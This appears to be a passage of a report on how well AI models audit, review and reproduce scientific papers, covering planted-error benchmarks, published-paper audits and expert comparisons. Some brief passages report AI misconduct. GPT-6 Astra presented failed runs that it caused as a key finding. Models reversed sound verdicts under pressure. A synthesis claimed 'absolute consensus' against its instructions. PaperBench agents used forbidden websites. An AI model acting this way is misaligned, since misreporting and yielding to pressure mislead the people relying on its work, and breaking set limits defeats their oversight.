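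*SciReview* shows how much false alarms can affect a model's score. Experts planted a small number of conceptual errors in research texts and tested three models from early 2026. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, the highest recall of the three. When a single false alarm disqualified a whole attempt, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. Few scientists would apply such a strict rule, since they can dismiss a mistaken comment in a few minutes. But an agent that rewrites a paper in response to every comment can damage a correct result when it acts on a false alarm.

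Researchers can measure false alarms by giving the same model the paper without the planted error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, using 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints in which they had planted a total of 357 errors. They tested 12 systems, including one of their own that retrieves cited papers, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to verify numbers. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another, even when both are new.

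An unedited paper may already contain mistakes. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an AI auditor reported problems in items the researchers had built to be free of errors, and several of the reports were correct. For instance, two files used different names for the same column of data, and a unit label contradicted the documentation. Counting every report on an unedited paper as a false alarm would make a model look less precise than it is, so someone has to check each report against the paper.

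## AI audits of published papers

Ordinary published papers don't come with a list of their errors, so when a model audits them, someone who knows the subject has to decide which of the errors it reports are real. False alarms then become the main burden, because dismissing one can take as long as confirming a real error.

### False alarms when most passages are sound

Suppose a set of papers contains 1,000 passages, of which 20 are wrong. A checker with 99% recall, about the best result so far on planted errors, flags about 20 real errors. Suppose it also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means that it flags one in 20 of the sound passages. There are 980 of those, so it also flags 49 passages with nothing wrong:

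$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.99 \times 20}{0.99 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980} = \frac{19.8}{68.8} \approx 29\%$$

The AI auditor hardly ever misses an error and correctly passes 95% of the sound passages, but about seven in ten of its reports are false alarms. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check each report, checking them all would take about 23 hours, including more than 16 hours on false alarms.

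Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. The table keeps recall at 99% and changes the other two numbers:

| Wrong passages per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 100 | 5% | 99 | 45 | 69% |
| 20 | 1% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Precision measured on one set of papers therefore doesn't carry over to another. A checker that does well on papers with many mistakes can produce mostly false alarms on papers with few.

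### Papers withdrawn for known errors

Authors who withdraw a paper from arXiv can leave a note explaining why. When the note describes some of the paper's errors, a model's findings can be checked against it. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected 1,225 papers withdrawn because of a critical error, such as a broken proof or a flawed analysis. They left out errors that no one could detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. They then tested five models from the first half of 2025 on 245 of the papers, about half of them in mathematics. Each model could report up to five problems and had no web access, since it might have found the withdrawal notes online.

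The notes show whether a model found the critical error, but not whether its other reports were right. Experts would have cost too much, so Zhang and Abernethy used two models as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and counted a report as real only if both judges accepted it. The table gives the results for papers supplied as PDFs, in percentages:

| Model | Found the known error | Precision (Gemini as judge) | Precision (o3 as judge) | Precision (both must agree) |
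|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 70.7 | 39.7 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 46.4 | 29.8 | 23.3 |
| o4-mini | 38.0 | 48.3 | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 | 51.1 | 47.5 | 36.4 |

The best model found about half of the known errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers, although every paper had a critical error. It did better when given the papers' LaTeX source instead of PDFs, finding 24.1% of the known errors, so the way it received PDFs probably caused some of its misses.

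The precision figures are much less certain because they depend heavily on which model judges the reports. Gemini accepted 70.7% of the reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while o3 accepted 39.7% of the same reports. Gemini also rated those reports 15.7 points higher than o3's, while o3 rated the two sets only 2.8 points apart, so Gemini may have favoured reports that resembled its own. In one case, Gemini accepted a report about an unnumbered equation as a match for an error in equation 13, on the grounds that the two were very probably the same equation. Requiring both judges to agree removes some mistakes of this kind, but no person checked the reports, so the precision estimate of 23% to 36% is rough.

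*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), another early test, collected 91 errors from 83 papers, each serious enough to cause a published correction or a retraction. The papers' authors helped confirm the errors. No model scored above about 21%. Current models would very probably do better on both tests, given how fast recall on planted errors has risen.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, went further and had people judge the reports. They built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and ignored matters of opinion such as novelty. To cut false alarms, a second GPT-5 checked the reports and discarded those it classed as wrong. The whole check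 cost less than $0.50 per paper.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Of these, 54.0% were in mathematics, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables or figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. It found at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so readers can infer almost nothing about a paper from the fact that it was flagged. Potentially serious mistakes, which could change a result or mislead a typical reader, appeared in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

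Some of the confirmed mistakes were small but would matter to anyone repeating the work. One robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others undermined a paper's main results. A paper on optimal control that peer reviewers accepted in 2020 compared two ways of choosing an action, one that always picks a single action and one that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof divided an action's probability under the first by its probability under the second, but this ratio is undefined because any single action in a continuous range has probability zero. According to the human reviewer, the mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

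To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 reports on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). This is far higher than Zhang and Abernethy's estimate, but the two studies differ in almost everything that affects precision. Bianchi's team used a newer model with a second pass, counted small slips as well as critical errors, and had people judge the reports.

The 83.2% figure is probably somewhat too high for the whole collection, for two reasons. First, all 60 papers came from the minority in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake. Such papers probably contain more real errors than the rest, and the example of the 1,000 passages shows how much that raises precision. Second, the judges were the study's own authors, who had built the checker. If the figure held everywhere, about 3.9 of the 4.66 reported mistakes per paper would be real. The true number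 of mistakes would be higher, because the checker missed 40% of the errors the team planted in a separate test.

The human reviewers and the checker agreed less about which mistakes were serious. The checker labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the reviewers labelled 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts.

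Errors in converting PDFs to text caused many of the 53 false alarms. One paper correctly stated that an error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the extraction software dropped the square root, and the checker reported the resulting $1/n$ as a mistake. In another paper, the checker misread the indentation in some pseudocode and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". Unusual notation also caused false alarms. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but Z usually means something else in AI papers, and the checker reported that Z was not a vector of probabilities. Bianchi and colleagues found the conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanations, so these false alarms took less time than most.

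The number of reported mistakes per paper has also grown, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices don't explain all of this, since the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Bianchi and colleagues don't report precision for each year, so more false alarms in recent papers could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. At the overall precision, about 0.6 of the 3.8 reports per NeurIPS paper in 2021 were false, leaving 3.2 real mistakes. For that number to have stayed level, about 2.7 of the 5.9 reports in 2025, nearly half, would have to be false.

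The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of those fixes correct, which is 75.8% of the fixes and 65% of the mistakes. An agent that applied every fix without review would have made 50 wrong changes.

### The astrophysics audit

In November 2026 Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the fuel company Terraform Industries, published an audit of astrophysics papers. He used Claude Opus 5.5, the model that performed best in the test on clinical trial reports. Handmer said he had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000, and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them uncorrected.

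Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replied within days. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the headline combines two very different checks. The audit screened 50,269 papers for signs such as leftover chatbot text, copied passages, retractions and forgotten notes to self, and found very little. The errors came from a closer check of only 659 papers, the 200 most cited and another 459 that Handmer added later. That check produced a list of 872 "major errors", or about 1.3 per paper. The audit's results imply that major errors are common among the papers it read closely, although a reader of the announcement might think that about one paper in 50 has a major error.

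Durrett asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia who works on simulations, to examine a few entries about papers he knew.

The first entry concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on how a galaxy's mass relates to its metallicity, the share of its gas made up of elements heavier than helium. More massive galaxies tend to have higher metallicity, and this relation has changed over the history of the universe. The paper compares simulated galaxies with observed ones. Astronomers can't measure metallicity directly in most distant galaxies, so they estimate it from the brightness of certain colours of light, using a conversion formula called a calibration. Different calibrations give different answers. According to the audit, the simulations matched the observed change over time only because the comparison mixed calibrations from different periods.

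Torrey thought that it was perhaps generous to say the simulations matched the observations, but that the paper had evidence for the claim and it was not an error. He said the audit's corrected version was barely readable and relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because any one calibration is known to be uncertain. Torrey had little reason to protect the 2015 paper, as he is an author of one of the later papers that the audit listed as critical of it. Claude seems to have noticed a real weakness in the comparison and reported it as a mistake, whereas someone who knows the field would treat it as a reason for caution.

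The fourth entry is also in dispute, but a calculation can settle the physics. A 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues presents a method for adding exploding stars to simulations of galaxies. When a star explodes, the program has to divide the momentum among the surrounding pieces of gas. Momentum has a direction, so the pushes from an explosion that is the same on all sides should cancel out. The simulation is too coarse to follow the early stage, when the blast gains outward momentum by sweeping up gas, so the method adds a boost to compensate. According to the audit, applying the boost to each neighbouring piece separately breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

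To illustrate the objection, suppose two pieces of gas on opposite sides of a star receive pushes of +10 and −10, which sum to zero. If the boost triples the first push and doubles the second, they become +30 and −20, and the explosion has created a net momentum of +10 from nothing. The paper would be wrong only if its boosts can differ in this way and the authors claimed that the boosted pushes, not just the original ones, conserve momentum exactly. A reader who looks only at the formula for the boost could easily miss a correction elsewhere in the method or a sentence that limits the claim. An expert can check both points in the paper, or simulate a single explosion and add up the momentum.

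Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own. That may be true, but we can't estimate how many from the total or from the few entries that Torrey happened to know. Experts could estimate the list's precision, the share of entries that are real errors, by checking a random sample. If they examined 100 entries and found 80 real, for example, the precision for the whole list would probably lie between 71% and 87%. Handmer does not seem to have answered the objections.

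Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, made a similar point about a different audit in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. She said that confidence in such an audit depends less on its headline number than on how its authors designed and validated the AI system. That audit looked for references to papers that don't exist, which are much easier to verify than a dispute about calibrations. Flemyng still wanted more detail, even though its authors had validated their method on 500 records.

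### Reports that are easier to check

AI audits are easier to check in mathematics, because a competent reader can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper of his own. He had long wondered whether a calculation in its last section was right, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed some of the functions it used.

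Five correct flags out of five is a small sample, and a checker with a true precision of only 50% would get the same result about once in 32 tries. The low number of flags is more informative, because a model that reports a problem in five of a few dozen papers uses a much higher threshold than one that reports several in almost every paper, and probably misses more.

An expert who rejects a model's report can also be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that had been marked incorrect on six sets of physics problems. In most of these cases, the reference solution, the question or the grading was at fault. On one set, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists corrected the solutions and repaired or removed faulty questions. These problems had single answers that others could verify, so the result is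 little evidence about expert judgments of whether a simulation matches observations well enough. But it is a good reason for experts to write down why they reject a report, as Torrey did, so that others can check their reasoning.

### One hundred economics papers

Economics journals have started using AI to check papers they are about to publish. In March 2026, several of the field's five leading journals were trying Refine, a tool that looks for errors in economics papers, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, said it found problems in at least a third of the papers that had already been refereed at top journals.

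In November *The Economist* published a larger check that it had arranged with Refine. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes it at length. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several leading models reviewed each paper, and a human reviewer then briefly checked the results for serious errors. The check flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten contained at least one grave error. The other problems concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text.

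Refine sells such checks, so it has an interest in finding that good journals publish errors, and it also drew the sample and ran the review. The finding about grave errors is still better supported than the other one, because a person looked for those errors. With only 100 papers, a result of one in ten is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%.

The figure of 4,158 issues is much harder to interpret. It comes to about 42 per paper, nine times as many as Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported in AI papers, but Refine counted matters of interpretation that their checker ignored. At 20 minutes each, the issues would take almost 1,400 hours to verify, and no one has published the share that turned out to be real. When the journal *Econometrica* was about to accept a paper by the economist Alexis Akira Toda, the editor ran it through Refine and asked the authors to respond to the report.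 Toda found the report sophisticated, but some of its statements were incorrect.

Like the other audits here, Refine's check worked from the papers themselves. Finding a mistake in the authors' code or data usually means rerunning the analysis.

### Who locates the flaw

The paper that the editor ran through Refine corrects an error in a 1985 article by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel prize. More than 2,000 works cite the article, and the error had gone unnoticed for 40 years. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested whether AI models could have found the error.

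Tirole's article is about bubbles, in which an asset's price exceeds the value of the income it will produce. In one step of a proof, he states that as this value per person shrinks towards zero, the interest rate must settle at the level it would have if the asset didn't exist. But the proof doesn't rule out that the economy instead runs down its capital towards zero while the interest rate rises without limit.

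Toda gave each tool the article, asked the chat models whether the proof of this proposition was correct, and then pressed them about the faulty step:

| Tool | First verdict | After guidance from Toda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | The proof is sound | Defended the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction |
| Refine | Several minor issues | Accepted that the proof was incomplete and built a counterexample, with some details missing |
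| Claude Opus 4.8 | The proposition is correct | Accepted that there was a gap, but its counterexample broke one of the proposition's assumptions |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The result is correct, but the proof isn't fully rigorous | Explained the gap after one hint, then built a complete counterexample |

None of the tools found the flaw at first. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro criticised a different step of the proof and described the faulty part as essentially correct. It identified the flaw after Toda asked a single question, why the interest rate had to settle, and it produced a different counterexample from the one Toda and his co-author had published.

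Toda considers this the cleanest of his experiments because he ran it in late May 2026, the same month the correction appeared, with ChatGPT's memory and web search turned off. However, a working version of the correction had been online since July 2025, so the model may have seen it in training. If so, that did not prevent it from endorsing the faulty step at first.

The result was different for a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. Its proof assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro saw from the first prompt that this is false and gave the counterexample

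$$a_t = \sin(\log(t+1))$$

which keeps swinging between −1 and 1, but more and more slowly, so that the jumps shrink to nothing. It then proved the original result in another way, which Toda found more elegant than his own published correction. Gemini called the same proof sound, and Claude called it essentially correct, until Toda challenged them. The correction to this paper had been public since 2023, so contamination could explain ChatGPT's success. The error may also just be easier to see, since it concerns a general fact about sequences and not the behaviour of a particular economy.

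Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This fits the Tirole experiment, but it fits the Kocherlakota one only if naming the proposition counts as guidance, which it probably should to some extent. Toda already knew the errors in the four papers he chose, so he could direct the models to the one result that was wrong. Someone auditing a journal doesn't know which of several hundred results to ask about.

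ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed only one well-aimed question to catch Tirole's error, so an auditor could ask a separate question about every step of every proof. This would cost little and would probably catch more errors of this kind. But most steps in published proofs are sound, and Gemini and Claude both changed their verdicts when Toda pressed them. If a model changes its verdict as readily when the proof is right, it would raise false alarms at many of the sound steps, and a person would have to check each one.

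## Comparisons with expert readers

Toda could grade the models because the flaw in Tirole's proof is a matter of fact, but many of a scientist's questions about a paper have no agreed answer to grade against. Someone deciding whether to build on the classifier paper may ask why the training method works, which of the paper's weaknesses matter most, and whether a gain of 3.6 points is worth pursuing. Two good answers to these questions can be very different, so researchers usually ask experts to rate a model's answers or compare them with a person's.

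Experts can judge insight, relevance and emphasis, but they can also reward an answer for sounding confident. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (Aggarwal, Chithra and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which human judges missed factual errors that experimenters had inserted and gave too much credit for dense presentation and signs of authority.

### Twenty papers on computer architecture

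Aggarwal and colleagues ran a comparison in computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Ten graduate students each analysed two recent conference papers in their own area, with a week for each paper and no help from language models. They answered four questions in roughly a paragraph each: how the mechanism works, what insight makes it work, where the evaluation is weak, and what the authors left unsaid.

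A system called Gauntlet answered the same questions about the same 20 papers. It runs Claude Opus 4.5 several times with different instructions. Five AI reviewers each read the whole paper separately. One focuses on the hardware mechanism, one on the choice of test programs and one on the simulation software. The other two act as specialists in the paper's topic. A final step combines the five reviews, with instructions to preserve their disagreements.

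The students then judged analyses of papers they hadn't analysed themselves, and a senior reader stood in for those who ran out of time. Each judge therefore compared Gauntlet's analysis with a colleague's. They preferred Gauntlet's in 15 of the 20 comparisons and the colleague's in four, with one tie. The table gives the average scores out of 5:

| Quality | Students | Gauntlet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the mechanism | 3.80 | 4.60 |
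| Depth of insight | 3.80 | 4.70 |
| Critical rigour | 3.65 | 4.75 |
| Appropriate confidence | 4.25 | 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 3.65 | 4.60 |

Gauntlet's lead over the students was clearest in critical rigour. Its criticisms pointed to specific missing comparisons and untested conditions, while the students' criticisms tended to be general. The difference in appropriate confidence was small enough to be due to chance.

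These scores measure how good an analysis looked to a trained reader. Judges only had to read the paper's abstract and introduction, and a judge who stopped there couldn't check most claims about the mechanism. The judges could also tell which analysis came from a model, because Gauntlet's style was uniform and exhaustive even after Aggarwal and colleagues tried to disguise it. That could have biased the scores in either direction. The students were volunteers who wrote a paragraph per question, so a senior researcher might have been harder to beat.

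In one comparison, Gauntlet misinterpreted the main contribution of a paper on a system called MagiCache and stated its error with full confidence. The judge gave Gauntlet 22 points out of 25 and the student 17, and called Gauntlet's review the stronger one. But the judge still clearly preferred the student's review, because Gauntlet's false claim had destroyed the judge's trust. The judge caught the mistake only because they knew the subject. Aggarwal and colleagues document no other confident error like this, but no expert has checked every claim in the 20 analyses, so there may be more.

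Gauntlet's other losses had more to do with explanation and emphasis. For two papers, the student explained the mechanism more fully, while Gauntlet used undefined shorthand or stayed too general. For a third, Gauntlet listed a trivial complaint about the paper's breakdown of one result beside a serious one about an unvalidated simulator, and the judge preferred the student's more focused review. A test with an answer key would probably miss this lack of focus, since every item on Gauntlet's list could be true.

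### One prompt or several reviewers

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether Gauntlet's structure helped by comparing it with a single detailed prompt that told Claude Opus 4.5 to act as a sceptical computer architect. Gauntlet beat this prompt on 94 of 98 papers (96%) and a one-sentence prompt on 97.

Gauntlet won 96% of the time, but its average lead over the detailed prompt was only 0.58 points out of 5. The judge was also a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. Aggarwal and colleagues randomised the order of the analyses but describe no check for the effect of length. Gauntlet also ran the model at least six times per paper, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation rather than from dividing the work among specialists.

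In a pilot with 22 papers, Gauntlet beat the detailed prompt 73% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 73% and 96%, so the win rate may depend on details of the set-up. Gauntlet's lead was smallest, and sometimes negative, on papers with one main idea, where a single focused reading was enough.

### A literature of 102 articles

A scientist entering a field has to work out which papers matter as well as what each one says. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A human review published in 2025 collected 102 articles that use the term and classified 18 as treating the subject substantially and 84 as mentioning it in passing.

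The tools first had to find the 102 articles. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15. Three chat assistants in their deep-research modes found 40, 16 and 7. When Al Kalbani logged in to a university library and ran the two coding agents again, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79.

Subscriptions explain only part of that gain, because logging in also got the agents past websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so before the login the agent found none of the society's 11 articles. Some older articles in other journals were available online only as scanned images, which a text search can't match.

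In the first searches, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A copilot that searches this way could wrongly label an idea as new because it missed the older article that proposed it.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles, which removed the search problem, and asked them to record how each article used the term. The tools were Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents that the user uploads. All three correctly classified the 18 substantial articles:

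| Tool | Passing mentions called substantial | Total called substantial | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 84 (79%) | 84 | 21% |
| NotebookLM | 65 of 84 (77%) | 83 | 22% |
| Claude Code | 34 of 84 (40%) | 52 | 35% |

Perfect recall means little here, because a tool that called every article substantial would also find all 18 substantial ones, with a precision of about 18% (18 of 102). The precision of Codex and NotebookLM was barely higher.

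The tools were much better at extracting text. Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code recorded matched its article word for word, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. They could find the sentence that mentioned the plume but often misjudged how much the article depended on it. Borderline cases can hardly account for all 66 disagreements, although the line between a passing mention and a substantial one is partly a matter of opinion, and Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every departure from the human classification as an error. An agent that misjudged articles in the same way would greatly overestimate how much research exists on a subject.

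### What the experts thought of the syntheses

The same three tools each wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten themes. Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which. Reviewer A was the lead author of the human review, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it. The table gives their average ratings out of 5 for accuracy and insight:

| Tool | Accuracy (A) | Insight (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (B) |
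|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Reviewer B's ratings fit that conclusion well, but Reviewer A rated Claude Code's synthesis almost as highly for insight as for accuracy. The reviewers gave identical ratings only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently.

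It is also unclear how much of the lack of insight is due to the models. The prompt required a source and page for every claim but included no instruction to interpret the articles, so the safest response was to stay close to them. The reviewers did not rate a human synthesis written under the same conditions, so we don't know how a person would have scored.

The experts' comments are more informative than their ratings. Both reviewers thought that all three tools overstated the agreement in the literature. One synthesis claimed "absolute consensus", although its instructions were to claim consensus only where the articles demonstrated it. Another error, describing the plume as a warm, moist layer, would have passed a check against the sources because several of the articles make the same mistake. The original 1968 definition describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer, and a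 reader needs to know the history of the term to catch the error.

The tools did better when they had to propose future research. Codex and Claude Code suggested projects close to those in the human review, such as tracing where the air comes from and studying plumes that produce no storms. NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps already identified in the articles. The prompt helped the tools somewhat, since four of its ten themes came from concerns in the human review. That review may also have been in the models' training data.

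### Judging which project is better

A scientist with a list of plausible projects still has to choose one. *TASTE*, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measures whether models can predict that choice in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 project proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

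The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model has to pick the one that researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, while the other models did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, based on how often the preferences matched the scores of people who had not taken part in the same discussion.

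If the 92 pairs were independent, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Claude Fable 5's score is at the edge of what luck could produce. The range is probably wider, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

Newer models did not do better. Claude Opus 5, released after Claude Fable 5, was among the models that scored no better than guessing. The lowest score in the test was about 41%.

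Each proposal answered a question about a research problem. Baig and colleagues found that models scored poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' estimates by up to 25 points.

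TASTE is an indirect test of how well a model judges papers, because it uses proposals. A proposal has no results, so the reader has to predict whether the project will work. A finished paper gives the reader more evidence, so models may judge papers better than proposals.

### Models at work in a research group

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, including writing short research reports and designing research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt at each task without human help.

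*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% on the rubric. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the rubric's easier conditions and missed the harder ones.

Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended ones such as designing experiments and interpreting results. One of their mistakes resembles a reader's failure to judge evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so a person reading the resulting paper might find an accurate number and a clear explanation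 but a false conclusion.

Epoch tested six models again in November, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and data tools as well as research, so the October average of 65% isn't a score for reading papers. Epoch also applied its own standards, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. The weakness at interpreting results is the most relevant finding, since judging a paper requires interpreting its results.

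Model judges can also favour their own output, according to research that Aggarwal and colleagues cite, so a model that reviews its own draft may approve weak work. AI reviewers can also be swayed by how a paper is presented, independently of its content.

### Why explanation and judgment come apart

A model can explain the classifier paper's training method from the text alone. To judge whether the work is worth building on, it needs facts that the paper may leave out, such as whether a simpler method would give the same gain or whether engineers still use this kind of classifier.

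The discussions in TASTE show how little of this depends on careful reading. Baig and colleagues recorded why the researchers disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
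| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreading or unclear writing caused 23% of the disagreements. More than half came from different expectations, different priorities or missing knowledge of earlier work. These problems can arise even when a reader understands every sentence of a proposal.

Judges usually preferred Claude Opus 4.5's Gauntlet analyses to the students', but the model scored no better than guessing on TASTE. The comparison is rough, because the subjects differ and the model had no team of AI reviewers on TASTE. Still, a good explanation of a paper is weak evidence that the model can tell whether the paper is important.

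### How far to trust expert agreement

Low agreement between a model and an expert is less worrying because experts also disagree with each other. In TASTE, experts' first judgments agreed only 53% of the time, which is about what chance would give. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only for the 65 of 353 comparisons that a researcher judged with strong confidence after discussion. Requiring a gap of at least two points raised it further.

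The 77% estimate therefore applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because one researcher had a clear preference. Choosing pairs this way was sensible, since a model can't learn much from labels that are mostly noise, but researchers would agree less often on ordinary pairs of proposals.

The experts may also have had too little time. One commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the time they spent discussing it, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. With more time to read and look up earlier work, the experts might have agreed more, though their priorities would probably still have differed.

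Agreement with human reviewers is also a weak measure of how well a model reviews papers. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's comments on papers overlapped with a human reviewer's by 30% to 39%, while two human reviewers' comments overlapped by 28% to 35%. By this measure, GPT-4 had already matched human reviewers. But two reviewers can raise different problems that are both real, and they can also raise the same problems and miss the ones that matter.

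Experts can also agree and be wrong. They may share the assumptions of their field, as the authors who called the Spanish plume moist did, or they may overlook errors, as human reviewers did with most of those deliberately added to the clinical-trial manuscripts. For a factual claim, such as Gauntlet's account of MagiCache, an expert who checks the paper closely is a better standard than a panel that rates its general quality.

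When judging how important research is, expert preference is still useful if a scientist wants a copilot to predict what colleagues will think, but it is less useful as a measure of which research will succeed. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* instead ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which requires no panel of experts. But citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is and how well known the authors are, so a model could predict them well without recognising good research. Scientists can also write rubrics for new work before they see it, which at least prevents a polished paper from changing the standard they judge it by.

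## Attempts to reproduce published studies

A rebuilt experiment produces a number that anyone can compare with the published one, whereas experts may never agree on whether a paper is important. Rebuilding an experiment also tests a reader's grasp of the method more strictly than explaining it does. Someone summarizing the classifier paper can write that the authors "gradually lowered the learning rate", but a program needs the starting value, the final value and the speed of the change. An agent writing that program has to find each of these details or choose one itself, and a wrong choice can change the result.

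### Rerunning code and rebuilding from the paper

People use the word "reproduce" for two tasks. One is rerunning a paper's original code, which requires an agent to download the right files, install compatible software and start the program. If the output matches the published number, the agent has confirmed that number without needing to understand the training method.

An agent that rebuilds the study has only the paper and must write the program itself. If it also gets 74.8%, it probably understood the method, and the paper probably describes the method well enough for others to use.

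A failed rerun usually points to a problem with the released files, while a failed rebuild can have several causes.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from a team at OpenAI, is the best-known test of reproducing papers. It uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, singled out in 2024. Each agent receives a paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify unclear points. The agent can browse the web but can't use the authors' code. The team searched the agents' logs for use of forbidden websites and gave 10 of the 646 runs a score of zero for it.

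The agent submits its code with a script that runs all the experiments. The testers run this script on a fresh computer, which helps them distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

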